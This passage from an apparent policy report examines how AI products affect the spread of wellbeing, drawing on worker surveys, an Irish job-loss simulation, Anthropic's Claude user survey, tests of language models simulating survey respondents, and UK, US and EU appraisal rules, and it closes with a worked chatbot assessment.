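All these results compare different people in a single year. Bryson and colleagues followed the same people over time only when studying the fear of being replaced by technology. The share of employees with this fear was about 8% in both 2018 and 2023. The researchers linked the 2018 answers to official records and found that people with the fear were no more likely than others to change occupation or start studying in the following years. People with the fear were more likely than others to become unemployed only in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

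Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's safety net and high level of trust may soften the effects of AI, but they would need data from other countries to test this. Recent American figures are less reassuring. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The Finnish and American survey questions differ, so the levels aren't comparable, but a rise this fast shows that findings from 2023 can quickly go out of date.

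Makridis has the most recent panel, with more than 30,000 US employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. Frequent AI users reported more burnout, by 0.115 standard deviations, if their employer had no clear AI strategy. With a clear strategy, the difference was only about 0.04, and frequent users were also about 0.20 standard deviations more engaged in their work. (Makridis describes both relationships as changing sign, but on these figures the link with burnout only shrinks.)

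Part of this pattern comes from differences between people. When Makridis compared each employee with the same employee at other times, the extra engagement associated with a clear AI strategy fell from 0.21 to 0.06 standard deviations. Only 26% of workers strongly agree that their employer has communicated such a strategy. If the employers that have done so also tend to offer better jobs, AI will most benefit people who are already doing well at work.

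The Finnish survey, Makridis's panel and the analysis by Bather and colleagues cover only people in work, so they leave out anyone who has lost a job to AI and not found another. These may be the people whose wellbeing has fallen most.

### Simulating job losses in Ireland

A simulation can include people who might lose their jobs before it happens. In Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, researchers at the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) and the Irish Department of Finance start from a survey of real households and work out what AI could do to their incomes. The method has four steps:

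1. Give each occupation an exposure score, based on how much of its work AI can do and how far AI would assist workers instead of replacing them.
2. Choose the size of the shock. In the central scenario, 7% of jobs disappear, wages rise by 2.6 percentage points for people who keep their jobs, and the return on capital rises by 0.4 points.
3. Distribute the job losses and wage gains across occupations according to their exposure, and add the capital gains to the incomes of people who own capital.
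4. Run the new earnings through a model of Ireland's taxes and benefits to get each household's disposable income, then calculate the Gini coefficient again.

In the central scenario, average disposable income falls, because lost jobs outweigh the gains in wages and capital income. Middle- and higher-income households lose most, since AI can do more of the work in well-paid occupations. Taxes and benefits absorb most of the loss for poorer households and about half of it for the richest. Doorley and colleagues also tried other scenarios. Average income did not change in some of them, but the Gini coefficient rose moderately in all of them.

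Inequality can rise even when better-off households lose the most. Suppose five households have incomes of €20,000 and five have €60,000, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Someone in one of the richer households then loses a job, leaving it with €30,000 after benefits, while the other four get a 2.6% raise. The richer five are worse off by nearly €5,000 on average, but the Gini rises to 0.27 because one household is now far behind the other four, and those four are further ahead of the poorer half. Capital gains, which go mostly to the very top, also raise the Gini.

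The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about the shock. The 7% figure comes from a 2023 US estimate that assumes AI replaces every job in which it could automate at least half the tasks. The Irish household survey also doesn't adequately capture the richest 1%, so the simulation may understate the gains from capital.

American workers expect a different pattern of job losses. *AI at Work* (2026), by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports a survey conducted with Ipsos in which 10% of workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job altogether, compared with 5% of high-wage workers. They could be wrong about the technology, but an exposure score measures what AI can do, not whom an employer will choose to dismiss. A senior lawyer may be better placed than a clerk to keep a job that AI could partly do.

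### What lost income leaves out

Converting the simulated incomes into life satisfaction with the logarithmic formula from the section on Kenya would understate the harm to people who lose their jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people without paid work and concludes that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income explains. Some of the strongest evidence comes from mass layoffs and factory closures, where workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The harm grows the longer someone is out of work.

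Unemployment seems to harm wellbeing partly because society expects people to work. In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even though their income and daily routine haven't changed. Retirees who chose to stop working generally do well. So an AI system that leads a 64-year-old to retire happily and one that puts a 40-year-old out of work could have the same effect on household income but very different effects on wellbeing.

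Unemployment lowers life satisfaction but often leaves people's day-to-day feelings much as they were, perhaps because many people don't enjoy working. A study that only measured how people felt yesterday might therefore miss most of the damage.

Leaving out the extra harm can even reverse the estimated effect on the spread. Suppose 7% of workers lose their jobs, and that, being better paid, they start out 0.4 points more satisfied than everyone else. Their household income falls by 30%, which the formula converts into a loss of 0.32 points. Assume, purely for illustration, that unemployment itself costs them one more point. If the standard deviation is 2.00 beforehand, and we ignore the small wage gains of other workers, the results are:

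| What the calculation includes | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income only | −0.02 | −0.003 |
| Lost income and unemployment itself | −0.09 | +0.011 |

Lost income alone brings these workers closer to everyone else, so the spread narrows slightly. The full loss takes them from 0.4 points above the others to 0.92 points below, so the spread widens. In general, the spread widens if the people who lose their jobs lose more than twice their initial lead in wellbeing.

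These changes are tiny, but the standard deviation isn't the best measure of what happens to the worst off. A worker who would have scored 5 falls to 3.7 with the full loss, low enough to count towards the UK's headline measure of low life satisfaction. With lost income alone, the worker stays above the cut-off.

The omission is most serious for low-paid workers. If benefits replace most of a cleaner's wages, the cleaner's simulated income hardly falls when the job is lost, but the cleaner still suffers the other harms of unemployment. Because the Irish model works with individual households and their jobs, researchers could add an estimate of these harms for each person who becomes unemployed, then calculate the spread of life satisfaction as well as income.

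## The survey of 2,000 Claude users and simulated survey respondents

National surveys rely on people's own accounts of how much they use AI. AI companies have exact records of use, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has compared some of its records with what users say about their lives. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) found that wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

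### What the users reported

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. Users rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, their self-knowledge and their relationships. In March, just under 70% said life was going well or very well. That is about the same share as in the World Values Survey, both in the US and worldwide, according to *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

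Two populations can match on this figure and still have very different spreads. In this invented example, answers run from 1 to 5, and 4 and 5 stand for "well" and "very well":

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 3.75 | 0.70 |
| Second population | 15% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 3.75 | 1.41 |

In both, 70% say life is going well or very well, but the second has twice the spread, and 15% of its people are at the bottom.

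Matching the public's satisfaction may not be a good sign either. Claude's users tend to come from richer households, and richer people are usually more satisfied. If Anthropic's respondents were also well off, we would expect them to be more satisfied than the public.

On the Claude website and app, time spent, days of use, number of conversations and length of membership had almost no relationship with any of the four scores. Deliberate use (using AI on purpose rather than out of habit) correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). People who feel in control of their lives may give high answers to all these questions, regardless of what AI does for them.

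Even if the correlation of 0.17 between deliberate use and life satisfaction were entirely causal, differences in deliberate use would account for only about 3% of the variance in life satisfaction (0.17 squared is 0.03). Making everyone equally deliberate would lower a standard deviation of 2.00 to 1.97.

Resignation about AI was more strongly linked to wellbeing. Some users told Anthropic they missed their old way of working but felt they had no choice about AI. 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports that the most resigned scored nearly a point lower on a five-point life satisfaction scale and 1.05 points lower on relationships. But unhappy people may feel resigned about many things, so this may not mean that resignation about AI made them unhappy.

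### The fall in felt capability

Between March and September, average life satisfaction barely changed, but average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. This drop of 0.09 could mean that everyone fell slightly, or that 9% of people fell by a full point and nobody else changed. The second would be much more worrying, but the average would be the same in both cases.

Scores fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Faisal gives this figure for capability as a whole, while 凤凰网 gives it for one question, about building new skills and knowledge. On that question, scores also fell among people aged 25 to 34, stayed about the same among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those over 55. The youngest group already had the lowest scores on all four measures, so the gap between young and old on this question probably widened.

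Greater use of Claude doesn't explain the fall, since people whose use increased felt slightly more capable. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make them feel less able. A comparison group of young people who didn't use AI would have shown whether scores fell among them too.

In 535 interviews, 25% of those aged 18 to 24 said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. But people who said this did not rate their capability any lower. They may have been counting what they could do with AI's help. If so, AI changed how they understood the question, and their scores could stay the same even if their unaided skills declined.

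Which product people use also varies with age and sex. People who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more heavily scored slightly higher on life satisfaction and capability. But 42% of users aged 35 to 44 had used it, compared with 24% of those aged 18 to 24. So had 36% of men, compared with 14% of women. If Claude Code causes the higher scores, its benefits are going disproportionately to men and people in mid-career.

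### What these data could show about spread

Only 28% of the March respondents answered in September, which could distort any comparison of spread between the two surveys. In the earlier population, a fifth of people are distressed and average 4 out of 10, while the rest average 7.5. If 14% of the distressed people and 31.5% of the others reply to a second survey, the overall response rate is 28% and the standard deviation falls from 2.05 to 1.83, even though nobody's wellbeing has changed. An app that raised the score of every distressed person in that population by 0.45 points would reduce the standard deviation by less.

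Anthropic can avoid part of this problem by comparing the same 624 people in both months. It could also check whether they differed in March from the other respondents. But neither step would identify people who left the survey because their lives got worse after March.

The survey questions, which Anthropic wrote itself, are another source of error. Their internal consistency, a measure of how well answers to related questions agree, was only 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. At 0.65, roughly a third of the variance in scores is noise, which inflates the standard deviation. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera it would have been "fairly easy" to use validated measures.

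If Anthropic published how many people gave each answer in each month, anyone could calculate the standard deviation, the share with low scores, the mean of the lowest 40% and the index of ordinal variation. A table comparing each person's March and September answers would also show how many of the least satisfied had improved and how many others had dropped to the lowest scores.

The most useful data to release would be the distribution of scores at each level of use, because scores could vary more among heavy users even though the correlations are near zero.

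With 624 people, only a fairly large change in the spread of answers over time would be detectable. If people's March and September answers correlate at 0.6 and roughly follow a bell curve, chance would typically change the standard deviation by about 3%. To be significant at the 5% level, a change would have to exceed about 6%, or 0.13 points if the standard deviation is 2. The real effect of a popular product is probably smaller than that.

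No data release could make up for the survey's lack of a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when randomly assigned a longer break from AI, an effect that a survey of people who all keep using a chatbot could easily miss. The Claude survey also leaves out people who never used Claude, including any harmed by other people's use of it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed out this conflict of interest, but said the findings matched what he had seen himself. To its credit, the company published the fall among young adults. But without the underlying distributions, outsiders can't check which results it chose to emphasise.

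### What outside researchers can see

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights then grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received descriptions of the categories and the number of conversations in each, but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish unflattering findings.

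The Oxford lab came closest to studying wellbeing. In its early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. These results concern feelings during a conversation, and a person who enjoys talking to a chatbot may still be dissatisfied with life.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows why the pilot's design rules out a study of the spread of wellbeing. The sample consists of conversations, not people, so someone with 200 conversations is 200 times as likely to appear as someone with one. Each study has a new sample, so researchers can't follow anyone over time. The privacy rules forbid releasing data that someone could match with other information about the same person, such as a life satisfaction score. The pilot also covered only personal plans,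 not the business plans through which many people use Claude at work.

The tool also drops any category with too few conversations or users, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. This protects the privacy of people with unusual problems, but it could hide the people at the bottom of the distribution. Also, if a question assumes that every conversation contains a problem, Claude will report one even where there is none. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford lab's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

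Some of these limits would not apply to a wellbeing survey. Outside researchers could choose the analysis without seeing anyone's answers. They could send Anthropic their code, and the company could run it on the linked answers and return only the standard deviations and other summary figures.

### Can language models stand in for missing respondents?

Anthropic has no September answers from most of its March respondents, and none at all from non-users. It could have a language model predict what these people would have said. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested such predictions against World Values Survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories.

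Six models received a profile of each person, with details such as age, country, job, education, income, recent hardship and trust in others, but not the person's answers about happiness or life satisfaction. The models then predicted the person's most likely life satisfaction score, from 1 to 10. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation within each of ten income groups and averaged the results:

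| | Average standard deviation within income groups | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

A model that gives one best guess per person unavoidably compresses the spread of scores somewhat. If two people have identical profiles but one would answer 4 and the other 8, the best guess for both is 6, which gets the average right but removes the gap between them. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions also compressed the spread, even though they were fitted to people's actual life satisfaction scores.

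If a model predicted the average score for each profile perfectly, then

variance of real scores = variance of predictions + average variance among people with the same profile

On this formula, Claude's predictions would be about right if the profiles explained 17% of the variance within income groups. For Gemini's, the figure would have to be 57%, which seems too high for a survey profile. Some of Gemini's wider spread may therefore come from random variation or exaggerated differences between people rather than greater accuracy. Powdthavee also warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences between models, because their default settings varied and each made only one prediction per person.

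The models did much better at predicting which groups have a wide spread. Dividing each group's standard deviation by the average for the same source removes the overall compression. Among real people, the poorest group's spread was 45% above average, the seventh group's was 15% below, and the richest group's was about average. For Claude, the figures were 58% above, 17% below and 22% above. All six models also correctly predicted a wider spread among unemployed people than among employed people. They broadly identified the income groups where very low satisfaction is most common, but often got the percentage wrong.

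Simulated answers would therefore be a poor replacement for those of people who drop out. Suppose 28% of a sample consists of real answers with a standard deviation of 2.17, and simulated answers from GPT-5.6 Luna make up the other 72%, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.86. The combined standard deviation would be 1.36, so wellbeing would appear to have become far more equal because of how the missing data were filled in.

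Scaling up the predictions would require real answers from similar people to measure how much the model had compressed its predictions. Asking the model for the chance of each possible score, instead of a single guess, might work better. Powdthavee cites earlier research in which models described the distribution of answers in a population more accurately than they simulated it.

### Changing only a person's income

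Predicting a product's effect is harder, because the model has to estimate what would happen if one part of someone's life changed. Powdthavee tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 of the profiles, giving each profile all ten income positions in turn and keeping everything else the same.

Average predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points for each step up in income, but the spread, again relative to its overall average, did not fall steadily. It was wider at both ends of the income range than in the middle, by about 21% compared with its lowest point. When Powdthavee instead removed income from the profiles, the spread of Claude's predictions was still narrower among people with higher actual incomes, and the slope hardly changed (−0.054 without income and −0.055 with it). The pattern must therefore come largely from other details, such as jobs, education and hardship. Gemini and DeepSeek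 gave similar results when income was removed, though the pattern weakened somewhat.

In the survey, the standard deviation of wellbeing falls by about 0.11 points with each step up in income group. If higher income caused that drop, an AI product that moved everyone up one step would narrow the spread within groups by about the same amount. But Claude's predictions show no steady narrowing when only income changes. Claude could be right, because richer people differ from poorer people in many ways besides income, and extra money alone may not narrow the spread. The survey can't settle this, since nobody's income was changed at random.

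A model that reproduces today's differences between groups may still be wrong about the effects a product would have. Powdthavee cites one study in which the realism of simulated data was a poor guide to whether a model could predict experimental effects, and another in which models ranked experimental effects well but misjudged their size. Neither realistic data nor a good ranking is enough to assess spread, which depends on small differences in how much people gain.

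For now, simulations are more useful for planning a survey. If a model predicts a wide spread of scores among unemployed people, researchers can recruit more of them to measure that group more precisely. To test whether models can do more, researchers could ask them to predict the full distribution of scores in both groups of a completed trial whose results the models haven't seen. They could then compare the predicted change in spread with the real one.

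## How official impact assessments weigh who gains and who loses

A trial can show who gained from an AI product and who lost, but not whether the gains justify the losses. Governments face that question whenever they plan a road or a regulation, and have written rules for answering it. Four documents come closest to covering AI's effects on wellbeing: the UK Treasury's Green Book, the US government's Circular A-4, the engineering standard IEEE 7010, and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. None of them specifies how much more a gain in wellbeing should count when it goes to someone who has little.

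### What the four documents require

The Green Book is the UK government's guide to comparing the costs and benefits of a proposal before it is approved. Departments must follow it when they plan significant spending, and it also covers regulations. It would apply to a plan to replace a government helpline with a chatbot, but not to a company's decision to release one. The current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, dates from February 2026. It makes the distribution of costs and benefits one of six factors in judging value for money. It also allows analysts to give more weight to money that goes to poorer households, but if they do, they "must present weighted estimates alongside unweighted estimates".

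HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the Green Book, brings life satisfaction into impact assessments by setting a monetary value for a WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It advises analysts to look beyond averages but offers no new guidance on inequality. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update the supplement, Chancellor Rachel Reeves announced no update, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

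The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses Circular A-4 to tell federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 version let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump had ordered OMB to return to the 2003 version. That version encourages analysts to describe who gains and who loses, according to a summary on the American Economic Association's website, but it has no income weights.

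The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, in 2020. This voluntary standard, which IEEE still lists as active, is the only one of the four that deals specifically with AI and wellbeing. It supplies wellbeing metrics and a process for using them, called a Well-Being Impact Assessment. Its stated aims include identifying "intended and unintended users" and the effects on them, so a team that follows it should notice if a product harms people it wasn't built for. But the stated aims don't include a rule for deciding whether to release, for example, a chatbot that raises life satisfaction among office workers and lowers it among unemployed people.

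Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They don't have to measure life satisfaction or add up benefits. The article normally wouldn't cover a companion chatbot for consumers.

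These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for the uses that Article 27 covers is 2 December 2027.

| | Status in December 2026 | Measures wellbeing? | Covers who gains and who loses? | Sets weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book and its wellbeing supplement | Current | Yes, as life satisfaction | Yes | By income only |
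| Circular A-4 (2023) | Rescinded | No, values effects in money | Yes | By income only |
| Circular A-4 (2003) | Reinstated | No, values effects in money | Yes, as a description | No |
| IEEE 7010 | Active, voluntary | Yes, with many indicators | Partly, through intended and unintended users | No |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Applies from December 2027 | No | Only who might be harmed | No |

### Weights for money

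The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights can correct for the lower value of extra money to richer people, so that a dollar in the analysis stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / group's income)^η

where η measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. The Green Book uses the national median as the reference, adjusts incomes for household size, and sets η at 1.3. The 2023 circular set it at 1.4, according to Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*.

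| Group's income | Weight at η = 1.0 | Weight at η = 1.3 | Weight at η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the median | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Half the median | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times the median | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Suppose an AI tool raises the incomes of people on twice the median by £300 a year and lowers the incomes of an equal number of people on half the median by £150. Without weights, the gains are twice the losses. At η = 1.3, the gain counts as £122 and the loss as £369, so the tool does more harm than good. The weighted losses exceed the gains at any η above 0.5, which is well below either government's figure.

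The size of η is open to dispute. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the UK but assumes 1.0 when it compares present and future consumption. The Treasury therefore assumes that the value of extra money falls faster with income among people today than across generations, which is hard to justify if both figures describe the same thing. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that every method of estimating how the value of money varies between people needs strong assumptions, and that analysts must therefore choose the weights by judgement.

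The formula also gives extreme results at the ends of the income scale. At η = 1.4, a pound for someone on a tenth of the median income counts about 630 times as much as a pound for someone on ten times the median. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth mentions the fear of a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on people with very low incomes outweigh effects on everyone else. The Green Book avoids most of these extremes by using the median income of a large group, but this hides the poorest people in the group.

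### One price for every point

The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. It derives the lower figure from £70,158, the government's value for a year of life in full health. It assumes that someone in full health scores 8 for life satisfaction and that a life at 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is therefore worth seven WELLBYs, or £10,023 each.

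The upper figure starts from the effect of income on life satisfaction. With b defined as in the Kenyan calculation (points per unit of log income), someone with income M would be willing to pay

price of one WELLBY = M/b

for a series of small improvements that add up to one point for a year. With average earnings of £30,673 and a b of 1.96, that gives £15,649. (To get 1.96, the Treasury converts an estimate from a 1–7 scale by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. The ratio of the steps between them is 10/6, which would bring the price down to about £14,700.)

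The Treasury then applies a single price to everyone: "The same WELLBY value should be applied to all individuals regardless of income". The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which compares methods of setting the price, confirms that a gain has the same value whether a person's wellbeing is low or high. One drawback it gives for a logarithmic alternative is that a loss of 0.7 points for one person would cost more than a loss of 0.1 for each of seven people, whereas both cost £9,100 with a single price.

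In our population of five, Product A gives the least satisfied person one point, worth £13,000 a year, and Product B gives someone near the top two points, worth £26,000. The Treasury's method therefore favours B. This is consistent with the government's practice of giving a poor household's money 2.5 times the usual weight, because income weights reflect how much money is worth to people, not whose wellbeing matters more.

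### Why WELLBYs don't need income weights

The formula for the upper price shows the problem with combining the two. Someone who earns half the average would pay £7,825 for a point of life satisfaction, and someone who earns twice the average would pay £31,299. If analysts used these amounts, the same relief from depression would count four times as much for the richer person, simply because they have more money. Income weights remove that advantage. At η = 1, which matches a logarithm, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and both amounts become £15,649.

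Using a single price for everyone therefore already makes the adjustment that income weights are meant to make. An analyst who also applied the weights would value a point of wellbeing at about £32,000 for a contented student on half the median income and £5,300 for a depressed lawyer on twice the median. To favour people with low wellbeing, and so the lawyer over the student, the analyst needs a weight that depends on wellbeing, such as the one set by ε in Atkinson's function.

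An invented example in the Treasury's guidance correctly weights the gain in income but not the gain in life satisfaction. A youth programme helps some unemployed people find work, and each of them gains £10,456 a year in wages, net of lost benefits. Because they are in the poorest fifth, the Treasury multiplies this by 2.4 to get £25,094. Having a job also raises their life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of the money. The Treasury values this at 0.46 × £13,000, or £5,980, and leaves it unweighted, for a total of £31,074 per person. Weighting the life satisfaction gain as well would have added £8,372 without any corresponding improvement in people's lives.

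An assessment of an AI product would often need to value both money and wellbeing. If a wellbeing app costs £240 a year, the fee counts as about £590 for someone on half the median income, because monetary effects are weighted by income. The improvement in that person's life satisfaction counts at the standard value, without this weighting.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. They answered the common objection that taxes discourage work by arguing that legal rules favouring the poor do too, because they also make a higher income less rewarding. They added that such rules also distort the activities they govern.

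Suppose a regulator must choose between two versions of an AI tool. One raises each high earner's income by £300, the other raises each low earner's income by £100, and neither changes the other group's income. If the two groups are the same size, the regulator can approve the £300 version, and the government can tax away half the gain and give it to the low earners. Everyone is then £150 better off, which both groups prefer to the £100 version. On this view, an assessment should report the average effect and leave redistribution to the tax system.

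The argument that losers can be compensated later is strong when a product's effects are financial, but only if the compensation is paid. In the Irish simulation of job losses, taxes and benefits absorbed much of the fall in household income, yet income inequality still rose in every scenario. Anyone who approves a product on the basis of later compensation should at least check which existing taxes and benefits would provide it.

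The argument works less well for wellbeing, because a tax can't return a lost friendship or a sense of purpose. Its defenders can reply that money could still make up for the loss, and the Treasury's method estimates how much would be needed. But that amount depends heavily on b, the effect of extra income on life satisfaction. Suppose a worker with an income of £20,000 loses 0.46 points of life satisfaction from losing a job, on top of the effect of the lost wages. If b is 1.96, an extra £5,300 a year would restore the worker's life satisfaction. The government's discussion paper, however, describes values from 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimates of the lasting effect of extra income. At 0.50 the worker would need an extra £30,000 a year, and at 0.35 about £54,000. No benefit system pays close to these amounts, so in practice the loss would remain.

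Tax offices also lack information about who has stopped seeing friends. They know people's incomes, but there are lonely people at every income level. Kaplow and Shavell were writing about income inequality, and their argument doesn't extend easily to differences that don't show up in income.

Gains and losses can also fall in different countries. A chatbot company may pay tax in the United States on profits from a product that harms users in Kenya, and no government collects from those who gain to compensate those users. National assessments don't address this, because the Green Book counts only the value to UK residents. Converting wellbeing into money at local prices would make the problem worse. By the formula M/b, a point of life satisfaction for someone who earns a twentieth of the UK average would be worth less than £800. A company with users in many countries should either count WELLBYs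 without converting them into money or use a single price everywhere.

### Publishing results by group

Glenn Blomquist, an economist who reviewed the draft of the 2023 circular, makes a more modest proposal in *Advice on Guidance*. He wants analysts to keep distributional weights out of the main estimates but also show net benefits for groups of interest, so that decision-makers can weigh efficiency against distribution themselves. He warns that estimates are hard to make for groups with little data, which often include the worst off.

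This suits an AI company, which has no democratic mandate to decide how much priority the worse off should get. But leaving out weights is also a value judgment. An unweighted total in money treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone, which almost nobody believes, and one in WELLBYs sets ε at 0, giving the worse off no extra priority, which many people reject.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of weights. Comparing men with women, for example, can miss a large change in the overall spread of wellbeing. The most useful way to study that spread is to group people by their life satisfaction before the product arrived, which neither the Green Book nor Circular A-4 requires. Companies could also group people by income, age and country, if they correct for the number of comparisons.

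Publishing the figures also leaves someone to decide what to do about them. A minister who approves a few large projects a year can study a table for each, but a company that tests thousands of changes can't do that and will rely on the average unless it has some other rule.

### Priority weights and floors

One such rule is to weight gains by how satisfied people were beforehand, using a range of values of ε instead of a single one. The Green Book already requires something similar for other uncertain assumptions. Analysts must consider how far a key figure, such as a cost, would have to change before an option stopped being good value, which the guidance calls a switching value. If they treated ε the same way, they wouldn't have to choose a single value for it.

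Weighting wellbeing is also less likely to produce extreme results than weighting income, because life satisfaction is scored only from 0 to 10. With a κ of 0.2 in the Kolm–Pollak function, a gain at 0 counts about 7.4 times as much as the same gain at 10, compared with 630 times in the income example. The weights in Atkinson's function grow without limit as scores approach 0, so analysts who report ε should check that a few people with scores of 0 don't determine the result.

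Anyone can widen a range until it includes the answer they want. An assessment is informative if it finds that a product is worthwhile for every ε between 0 and 3. But if the verdict changes at 0.9, readers still have to decide whether ε should be above or below 0.9, and surveys of public opinion don't agree.

Some people would forbid any net harm to people below a threshold, such as a life satisfaction score of 4, however much other people gain. Of the positions, this is the closest to the spirit of Article 27, under which the assessment concerns harm and a large benefit to other people doesn't cancel it. The rule is also easy to explain, and it still applies when millions of contented users would each gain a little.

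A floor applied literally, though, has unacceptable results. It would reject a product that raised almost everyone's satisfaction by half a point if the least satisfied group's fell by a hundredth of a point. If the floor protected each individual, hardly any product with millions of users could pass, since someone will always be worse off. If it protected only the group's average, a company could harm some of the least satisfied people and offset that by helping others in the group. Holding back a product can also hurt people below the threshold when their alternative is worse.

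The burden of proof also matters, because a small trial can easily miss real harm to very dissatisfied people. A workable floor would require the whole confidence interval to exclude losses larger than some small amount, such as 0.1 points. A breach would lead to a redesign or a fuller review instead of an automatic ban. LinkedIn similarly treated its inequality alerts as a reason to look more closely.

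The best approach for AI products seems to be publishing unweighted results by baseline wellbeing, reporting the value of ε at which the verdict changes, and using a floor to trigger a review. This doesn't require the company to decide how much equality is worth, and it keeps the average from hiding a loss among the worst-off users.

### A specimen assessment

In this invented example, a company plans to release a friendlier version of a companion chatbot. In a year-long trial, it gives the new version to a random half of 100,000 adult users and leaves the rest with the old one. It asks everyone about their life satisfaction before the trial and at the end.

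| Life satisfaction before the trial | Share of users | Average score beforehand | Effect of the new version (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 10% | 3.0 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) |
| 5–6 | 20% | 5.5 | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
| 7–8 | 50% | 7.5 | +0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) |
| 9–10 | 20% | 9.3 | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |
| All users | 100% | 7.0 | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |

The new version raises life satisfaction by 0.03 points on average. If the effect lasted a full year, this would come to 30,000 WELLBYs per million users, or £390 million at the Treasury's price.

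Per million users, the 100,000 least satisfied at baseline lose 20,000 WELLBYs in total, and more satisfied users gain 50,000. The standard deviation rises from 1.80 to 1.87. The new version breaches a floor at 4, because even the most favourable end of the interval is a loss of 0.14.

The old version becomes preferable once ε exceeds about 0.9. Holding the other estimates fixed, this threshold could be as low as 0.65 or as high as 1.3 across the confidence interval for the loss in the lowest band. With the Kolm–Pollak function, the threshold is a κ of about 0.19. These calculations give everyone in a band the band's average score, whereas a real assessment would use individual answers.

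The trial doesn't cover people who don't use the chatbot, anyone under 18, or effects that take more than a year to appear.

Someone who counts only the average would release the new version, as would someone who accepts the ε of 0.48 from Layard and Oparina's survey. The study by Cooper and colleagues implies an ε of about 1.8 or more, which would favour keeping the old version.

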